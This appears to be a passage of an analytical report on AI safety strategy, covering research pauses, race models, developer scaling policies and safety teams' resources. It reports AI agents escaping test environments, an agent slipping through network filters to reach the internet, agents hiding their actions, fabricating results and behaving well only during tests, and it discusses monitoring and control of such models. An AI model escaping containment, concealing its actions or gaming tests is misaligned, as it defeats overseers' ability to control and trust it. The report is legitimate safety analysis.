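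An invented research programme, Dogwood, shows why hiring is a poor substitute for time when the work is mostly serial. Dogwood wants a reliable way to detect scheming. It has to complete eight steps that take a year each and can't overlap, followed by 20 person-years of parallel work:

years needed = 8 + 20 / number of researchers

| Researchers | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 9 |
| 40 | 8.5 |
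| 200 | 8.1 |

Doubling the staff from 10 to 20 cuts Dogwood from ten years to nine, and doubling it again saves another six months. If a developer plans to build a dangerous model in seven years, no amount of hiring will get Dogwood finished first, but a three-year delay will let the original ten people finish in time.

Real research is less rigid than this, because a bigger team can try several theories at once and get through a step faster. Nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial. Most of the automated research described earlier was closer to parallel, since it involved many short attempts at the same measurable goal.

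### When to spend a lead

A company that is ahead of its rivals can slow down once before they catch up, so it has to choose when. A draft roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario about how to handle advanced AI, advises a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months to slow down late. The company would keep scaling, and use its AIs for safety work under close supervision, until they are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. It would then pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It would keep a little of the lead in reserve, because the AIs will also need time to be careful once they are in charge of the research.

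The reason to pause later is that better AIs would do more safety work in each month of the pause. Suppose that five of Dogwood's eight serial years are thinking and three are waiting for experiments to finish. AIs that think ten times as fast as people would cut the thinking to six months, which hiring more people couldn't do. With enough copies, the parallel work would take almost no time, so the whole programme would take 3.5 years. A one-year pause would then cover 29% of the programme, compared with 10% for a one-year pause now with ten researchers. But if two of the five thinking years are spent on judgements that only people can make reliably, the programme would take 5.3 years and the later pause would cover 19% of it.

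Several things could go wrong with this plan. The company has to reach the stopping point safely, and the roadmap makes an exception for cases where supervision stops working before then. The company also has to notice when it gets there, and Alder's mistaken tests in the earlier example show how it could overshoot. Finally, it has to be willing to stop when its model is most valuable. The roadmap forecasts that companies will in practice scale past the right stopping point. Even if a company follows the advice, the roadmap treats a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, because the lead is so short.

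An earlier slowdown also gives human theorists time to work out what to ask the AIs to do, which matters if people will still be making the fuzzy judgements. If a rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, it slows down whenever the leader does, so the leader may lose little of its lead.

On balance, a company that can delay for only three months seems right to save that time for later, because three months of human research now would barely matter. But a government can slow all the companies in its country at once, so an early slowdown doesn't have to use up any company's lead over domestic rivals.

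### A slowdown of ten years

In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommend Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, one of the forecasters, describes spreading development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of AI chips, move existing chips into data centres that both can inspect, and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant humans and put billions of copies to work on alignment. The plan relies mainly on keeping these AIs in guarded data centres, where AIs from other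 companies and countries monitor them, so nobody has to assume that they are aligned.

Plan A combines an early slowdown with a late pause, and most of the alignment work still happens late. The forecasters don't recommend stopping now for fifty years, mainly because they doubt any agreement would last that long. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. The forecasters also estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a cheating government would need more than a decade to build something decisive with them. A much longer pause would give that government time to succeed. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 argues that it is better for the race to resume early under good conditions than late in the chaos after a treaty collapses.

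Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued for a longer halt, of 25 years or more, partly so that people could raise human intelligence before attempting alignment. The group includes such an option, Plan S, and one of its members granted that it might be the better plan. The choice depends partly on how much of the remaining work has to be done in sequence. If Dogwood needs 30 years of human thought that AI can't speed up, ten years is too short, and it's unclear whether any treaty could hold for 30.

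### What delay costs

Carlsmith's rough test is that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than the combined risks of waiting. If safe superintelligence would cure most diseases, each year without it means deaths it could have prevented. About 0.75% of people die each year, on Carlsmith's estimate, and civilization faces perhaps a 0.1% annual risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI.

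Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety research halves it. The first year removes 10 percentage points, the next three remove 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the fifth removes only about 0.6. Someone who cares only about people alive today should go ahead after four years. Someone who cares only about civilization's survival should wait for seven, because they compare each year's gain with 0.1%. But if the pause produces no safety progress, it is a loss from the first year, however high the risk is, a point the philosopher Nick Bostrom stresses. In his model limited to the interests of people now alive, a delay of a few years is about the longest worth having, even if the initial risk is 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

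Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% estimate of the annual risk of death is too high and that future generations deserve a lot of weight. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would wait at least several years. He also criticises advocates of restraint who would pause over a 1% risk without asking how quickly research is reducing it, or who would demand something like a formal proof before resuming. This seems right, though the arithmetic depends on an estimate of the remaining risk, which nobody can measure well.

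Rivals limit how long a pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. This progress would probably slow if fewer people were working on it, but governments can't inspect ideas as easily as data centres. Carlsmith is therefore somewhat confident that a large coalition could manage a few years of restraint, but doubts that it could manage decades.

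Rivals don't always have a reason to rush, however. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the other country rushes, you would rather build it first. But if it goes slowly, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries can then go slowly without being forced to, if each believes the other will. This reasoning fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

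An agreement also needs a way to end. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator who keeps its secrets. Between the United States and China, showing inspectors why a new model is safe could mean revealing how to build it. If the two countries solve this by merging their projects, or if one imposes the rules by force, they concentrate a great deal of power, which is the downside that worries Carlsmith most. A badly designed agreement could also hand a democracy's lead to a dictatorship.

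The objection most relevant to research is that researchers can learn less from weak models. A method that stops today's models from lying may fail on a model that can tell when people are checking. This is a good argument against one very long pause at a low level of capability. It's weaker against Carlsmith's preferred scheme, in which developers stop at each new level until they can show that the next is safe, because researchers then always have the strongest models that anyone can handle. Developers also still have things to learn from current models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described new kinds of failure that the company's standard tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, which caused a small delay, then used the failures to build new tests and improve alignment.

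### The delays of 2026

The milder kinds of delay have all happened, but nobody has tried an international slowdown yet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, but said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

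In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted those organisations to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The restriction had no fixed end date, since Anthropic did not plan to release that particular model to everyone. This kind of delay makes the world safer from a misbehaving AI, which counts as safety progress in Carlsmith's sense, but repairing software doesn't make any model better aligned.

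The US government caused the next two delays. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, treats this as licensing in practice, although the government's official framework is voluntary. It is hard for outsiders to judge the evidence behind the government's decisions. The Information reported that as late as November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Neither delay is known to have produced an alignment result, and the government didn't require any alignment work in either case. Developers can also keep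 training new models while customers have no access to a withdrawn one.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which the company decided on itself, was the first to stop frontier training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives two reasons for it: the Hugging Face hack, and early evidence that the upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for good results, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

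Most of the work OpenAI describes was on security and monitoring. Before the hack, it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all such runs with its stronger models. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It is an alignment tax that continues after the pause ends. Fortune (2026) reports that staff must stop a run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

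The pause did lead to some alignment work. OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, with rewards that were better at detecting unsafe behaviour and more training in honesty. It also gave safety and alignment experiments priority in the move to its new secure systems. Having to move them shows that strict security during a pause can delay alignment experiments along with everything else. The extra time also improved risk evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

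Anthropic made a similar shift over the summer without a general pause. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had escaped from a test environment, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its training environments and stopped non-essential training. The engineers worked mainly on containing models, which is easier to staff quickly than alignment research.

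OpenAI announced another pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information had found a gap in the filters around its test environment and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The Hugging Face hack in July had lasted several days. The two incidents differed in other ways, but the contrast is the best evidence that the summer's work on monitoring helped.

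The evidence on alignment is less encouraging. OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of escape, and the agent escaped anyway. OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with additional alignment measures, a more serious response than fixing the filter. But the pause ended within two weeks of the escape, which is very little time to find out why the penalty failed. Two weeks would be about 0.4% of the programme on Dogwood's schedule.

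The September pause had more effect on procedure. While it was still under way, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again, and for now the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

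## How does racing change what developers spend on safety?

A company that pauses for safety, or spends heavily on it, has to worry about rivals that do neither. Frontier developers don't publish reliable figures for their safety spending, so nobody can measure directly how competition affects it. Most of what researchers know comes from mathematical models of races and from safety policies in which companies say how they will respond to careless rivals.

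### A race between teams that can cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each can go faster by skimping on safety. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or its skill at building AI. Each team gets a random c, and every value between 0 and μ is equally likely.
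- μ (the Greek letter mu) is the spread of capability. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When μ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins and switches on its AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

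Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think real AI projects are close to this, since they know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

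s = μ/(ne), or 1 if μ/(ne) is more than 1

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the chance is 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because a team with a small chance of winning seldom faces the consequences of its own recklessness, so it has less reason to be careful. If enmity is halved, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose 2/5, for a 60% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and build trust.

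### What rivals know about each other

Teams in this model become more reckless when they know more. The table shows the chance of disaster when e = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

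A team that knows it is weak will cut corners on safety, because that is its only chance of winning. But if each team knows only its own capability, a weak team can win only when all the others are weak too, which is unlikely when μ is large. When every team's capability is public, the danger arises when the second-best team is close behind the leader, which is much more common than every team being weak.

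Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead and e = 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. It will do so, since a nearly 40% chance of success is better than losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.1, where the second team can no longer win by choosing a lower level. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

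Making teams' capabilities public can also lower the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% if both teams' capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

The result also depends on how much luck matters. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If two rivals have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

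exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m = 1, 65% when m = 6 and 99% when m = 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their main example, making capabilities public increases the risk only if m is above about 6. In less decisive races publicity is safer on average, because rivals who find out that they are far apart compete less.

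The early work on nuclear weapons shows how behaviour changes as a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was starting a huge secret programme.

Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also start a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviets had 4.

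Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes frontier AI fairly well. But in the models someone wins permanently, whereas AI companies have so far repeatedly overtaken one another. The models fit better the closer companies think they are to an AI that would give its owner a lasting advantage.

Another unrealistic assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. The Hugging Face hack showed that a developer can do serious damage before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters. If it matters as much as the winner's, teams with maximum enmity and no information about capability choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's mattered, because each team's caution protects it from only half the danger.

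Real people may not weigh risks as carefully as these teams do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, and neither the level of risk nor their personal attitudes to risk explained those choices well. Company boards have more time and more to lose than players in a game, but if they behave similarly, showing them that a model is dangerous will do little to slow them down while they are behind.

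### When better safety methods lead to more risk

The models so far assume that a team can increase safety simply by going slower. Alignment research should let a team reach the same level of safety with less delay, but a developer can use the time saved to improve capability.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier, can release a modest system with a 2% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 10% chance. It will accept a risk of up to 6% to stay ahead of Birch, so it releases the modest one. Then researchers find an alignment method that halves the powerful system's risk to 5%. Alder releases that system instead, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 5%. If the method had cut the risk to 1%, the chance of disaster would have fallen.

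Safety advances can lead developers to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how this can happen between two countries. In each period, a country can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. In an example with low enmity, both countries always deploy their most powerful version if the chance that doing so causes a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they wait while one is ahead and use the weaker version if they draw level. A safety advance that lowers this chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes the race riskier overall.

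This happens only if the countries were holding back from the most dangerous versions. Once they deploy those at every stage, they can't become more reckless, and further safety advances reduce the risk. Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes a safety advance more likely to help, because the countries are more likely to be deploying the most dangerous versions already.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a country that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If the lagging country hates losing and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning, it may deploy that technology before it knows how to do so safely. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk.

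Risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of safety research without reversing it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* introduces an interactive version of a related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. In that model, safety research raises overall risk only if the safety method works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It also notes that safety improvements always help when companies are at a "performance boundary", where further performance gains would be prohibitively expensive, because the companies can't trade extra safety for extra performance.

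Today's developers hold back some of their strongest models, so they could offset a safety advance by releasing them. Under their safety policies, they release stronger models once they have stronger safeguards. This is reasonable if they measure the remaining risk accurately, which nobody can yet do well. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the overall risk. But withholding alignment research keeps others from using it, and a small advance does harm only under narrow conditions, so publishing seems right in most cases.

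*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, which models the price of computing power, concludes that subsidizing safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably improve safety unless they care much more about it than their competitors do.

Racing can also reduce the supply of alignment methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Each side would then have to repeat work the other had already done.

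### What companies have promised to do about rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

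On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

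Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous level of capability would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove it was high. The US government was also more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the strictest protections may be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

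The new policy still has some commitments that depend on rivals. They concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.

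The first commitment resembles the leader's strategy in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader takes more safety precautions when its lead is bigger. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless rival. If Anthropic goes ahead in that situation partly because its rivals are dangerous anyway, it must explain this in a published risk report. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. By July 2026, Anthropic had added, without promising to pause, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

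Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Both have a point. The old promise was weaker than many people thought, but Anthropic would have had to break it openly to release a model without the required protections, whereas now it can release one by publishing an argument for doing so.

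The old policy did affect what Anthropic spent on safety. The company says it led to better filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had the resources to develop these filters on its own. Within months of the policy's announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Competition can therefore spread safety practices as well as discourage them, at least when the practices take few resources.

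Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, have allowed for changes if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". In that case, OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

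This kind of reasoning works better for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's unprotected model, removing the protections from a second model may not add much danger. But a misaligned model adds its own risk even if a rival's model is also misaligned. If each of two models has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, so the second model adds nearly as much risk as the first. A company could therefore meet OpenAI's third condition fairly easily when relaxing a weapons filter, but should seldom be able to meet it when relaxing alignment safeguards.

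Both policies also require a company to judge its competitors' safety from outside, when it has a financial interest in the answer. An executive can sincerely overestimate how reckless a rival is, and so make the same kind of mistake as the US Air Force.

So far, OpenAI has behaved better than its clause requires. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August. It also paused some training and took on expensive monitoring while competition was intense. This doesn't fit a simple race to the bottom. But the company acted after a public accident, so the pauses don't show how much it would spend on a danger that nobody outside had noticed.

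### Which alignment problems will customers pay to fix?

Making an AI system safer often doesn't reduce its performance, though Armstrong's and Trager's groups assume in their models that it does. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of Armstrong's model, argued that teams have an incentive to be safe in at least some respects, because otherwise their systems won't be effective in the real world. A company that wants an agent to manage its accounts will pay more for one that follows instructions and admits its mistakes. Training on human feedback is alignment research that also made chatbots much more useful as products.

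Customers pay to fix an alignment problem only if they can notice it and it harms them. More competition therefore leads developers to spend more on those problems, but it doesn't necessarily increase total spending on alignment.

| Problem | Can a buyer notice? | Who bears most of the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions or deleting files | Usually | The buyer |
| Fabricating results | Often, if the buyer checks the work | The buyer |
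| Sycophancy | Sometimes, but many users enjoy it | The buyer, gradually |
| Hacking another company to finish a task | Rarely | The other company |
| Behaving well only during tests | Hardly ever | The buyer and others |
| Scheming to gain power later | Not until too late | Everyone |

Rare failures are hard for buyers to see, even when the symptoms are obvious. Suppose an agent destroys important data once in 10 million tasks. A customer who runs 10,000 tasks a month would see this about once in 83 years. A developer with a thousand such customers would have about one case a month and could find the problem by pooling their reports, but most buyers would have no reason to choose a competitor whose agent doesn't have it.

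Customers can also reward a fix that hides the problem. If a model fabricates test results, training might make it more honest or might make its fabrications more convincing. A buyer who can't tell the difference will be satisfied with either. This is a practical concern because METR's 2026 review of incidents included agents that tried to hide what they had done.

The market argument is therefore strong for everyday reliability but weak for failures that could lead to loss of control. Market pressure may still help with those failures indirectly, because a company that sells reliable agents has to build monitoring tools, employ people who study model behaviour and find out why training goes wrong, and some of that work will be useful against scheming. But a developer under pressure from rivals will spend any extra money on the problems that lose it customers, so research on hidden failures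 needs another source of support, such as philanthropy, regulation, or managers who care about it for its own sake.

### Attempts to agree on limits in autumn 2026

Rivals could avoid much of this pressure if they all became more careful together. When the five teams have μ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has a one in five chance of winning, so its chance of winning with an AI that works is 4%. If all five agree on complete safety, each still has a one in five chance of winning, but the AI always works, so each team's chance of winning with a working AI rises to 20%.

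A team can gain by cheating on the agreement. If one team secretly drops to a safety level of 0.5 while the others keep the agreement, its chance of winning rises to 69%. Half of those wins end in disaster, but its chance of winning safely still rises from 20% to 35%. An agreement therefore needs a way to check that every team is keeping to it.

Leaders at OpenAI called for such an agreement in November 2026. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants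 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a series of steps and says developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each one. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people became more capable.

OpenAI's argument matches the race models, in which a company that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

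To tell when a model reaches a limit, Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct next word a 10% probability has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 20%, its perplexity falls to 5. The measure gives every developer a single number on the same scale, and OpenAI published how its scores had changed over time. It proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

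Perplexity is an incomplete measure of capability, though. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using tools and finishing long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity can differ widely in what they can do. A developer could also deliberately worsen its model's score, for example by leaving out training text that resembles the test.

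The gap left by reinforcement learning is the more serious problem for alignment. OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning in August because of safety concerns, and a limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to do more of it. Adding tests of models' abilities on long tasks would reduce the problem, but it would also bring back the ambiguity Anthropic ran into with biology.

The monitoring check could do more for alignment than the yardstick because it would make every participating developer spend money on a kind of safety that customers hardly notice. This would only work if the developers agreed on a monitoring standard expensive enough to matter and let someone other than the model's developer decide whether a model meets it.

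## How do the working conditions of safety teams affect their research?

Most of the people who could check a frontier developer's models work for that developer, which controls nearly everything they need. Suppose Alder's safety team has a training method that might make models less deceptive. To test it, the team trains ten copies of a model, five with the method and five without, because a single pair could differ by luck. Each copy takes a week to train, so the test takes one week if the team has enough chips to train all ten at once. If Alder releases the model in four weeks and the team can train only two copies at a time, the full test takes five weeks, and the team must either report after the release or train fewer copies and risk mistaking luck for an effect.

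More computing power can partly make up for a short deadline, but neither computing power nor time can replace access to the newest models, because some failures appear only in very capable systems. For example, a model can behave well just for a test only if it can recognize the test, so researchers who have only last year's model may be unable to study this behavior.

Long projects also need managers who stay. Each new head of safety has to decide again whether a project should keep its computing chips, and a theory that may be useful in three years is harder to defend than a filter that ships next month. Researchers also need freedom to publish, so that outsiders can find mistakes and other developers can use their methods. In the earlier example, Birch benefited from Alder's safety work only because Alder published it.

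Researchers also need to be able to tell management that a model is unsafe without risking their careers. If they can't, they have a reason to pick questions whose answers won't upset anyone. The research lost this way is especially hard to notice because no one proposes it.

### Yudkowsky's checklist

In 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AI project would look like, and he answered with *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in May 2022 with few changes. Bensinger said in the comments that staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a rewrite they liked. Yudkowsky grades a project on each dimension as "token", "improving" or "adequate", and some dimensions have higher grades. The table describes the adequate level for each dimension and how much of it an outsider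 could verify today.

| Dimension | An adequate project | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | Who sits on the board and what legal powers they have, but not what they would do in a crisis |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep dangerous ideas secret, and staff see only what they need | Leaks and publications |
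| Operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the system without an unusual effort | Very little without an audit |
| Common good commitment | Leaders are explicitly committed to humanity's long-term good and put avoiding harm first | Charters, legal duties and past conduct |
| Alignment mindset | The technical lead can invent deep alignment measures and has almost unlimited authority to use them | Published research and the lead's formal position |
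| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else | Staff, spending and model performance, approximately |

Resources are the easiest quality for outsiders to check, and alignment mindset is the hardest. Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of improving mindset "the real killer", because people who lack it can't easily recognise who has it. In 2017 he thought a new project would essentially have to rely on him or Nate Soares to supply it, or possibly on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. This standard is of little use to a donor or regulator because it depends on trusting those three people.

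Yudkowsky also judged that OpenAI was doing significantly better safety research than DeepMind, Google's AI company, but lagged behind DeepMind in several other ways. This suggests that a company can employ good researchers and still be a bad place to build a dangerous system.

The list leaves out release deadlines, job security and the freedom to publish. Yudkowsky was describing a project in which the person responsible for alignment has the final say on technical matters and so needs no protection from management, but real safety teams do need it. Closure can also conflict with their work, since a paper on how to monitor a model may reveal how the model was built. A company that follows Yudkowsky's advice strictly would have to discipline staff who share too much, even with safety researchers elsewhere.

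### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people, and its main plan was to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, for use over the four years.

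That promise was less generous than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the chips OpenAI had in 2023, and its supply was growing fast. If the supply doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the total after two years. The announcement also didn't specify how much the team would get in any particular year, so a manager could refuse a request without clearly breaking the promise.

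In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to getting its 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the matter told him that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI has not published how much computing power the team received.

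More people left over the summer. Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI before starting the AI Futures Project, told Fortune (2024) that a group of about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI had shrunk to about 16. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AI risk. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

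In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, also left, and the company disbanded the team. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that his reasons included limits on what he could publish. He accepted that a company has good reasons to review what its staff publish, but wanted to write about more topics, and more independently, than OpenAI's review allowed.

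Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, limits publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had begun to hold back some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because the paper might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws and said it routinely published them after warning the companies affected.

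### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI created another team, Mission Alignment, in 2024 to keep its development of very advanced AI true to its founding mission, and dissolved it in February 2026. According to Tech Brew (2026), the team had seven members, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up". Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist and left the company in the summer.

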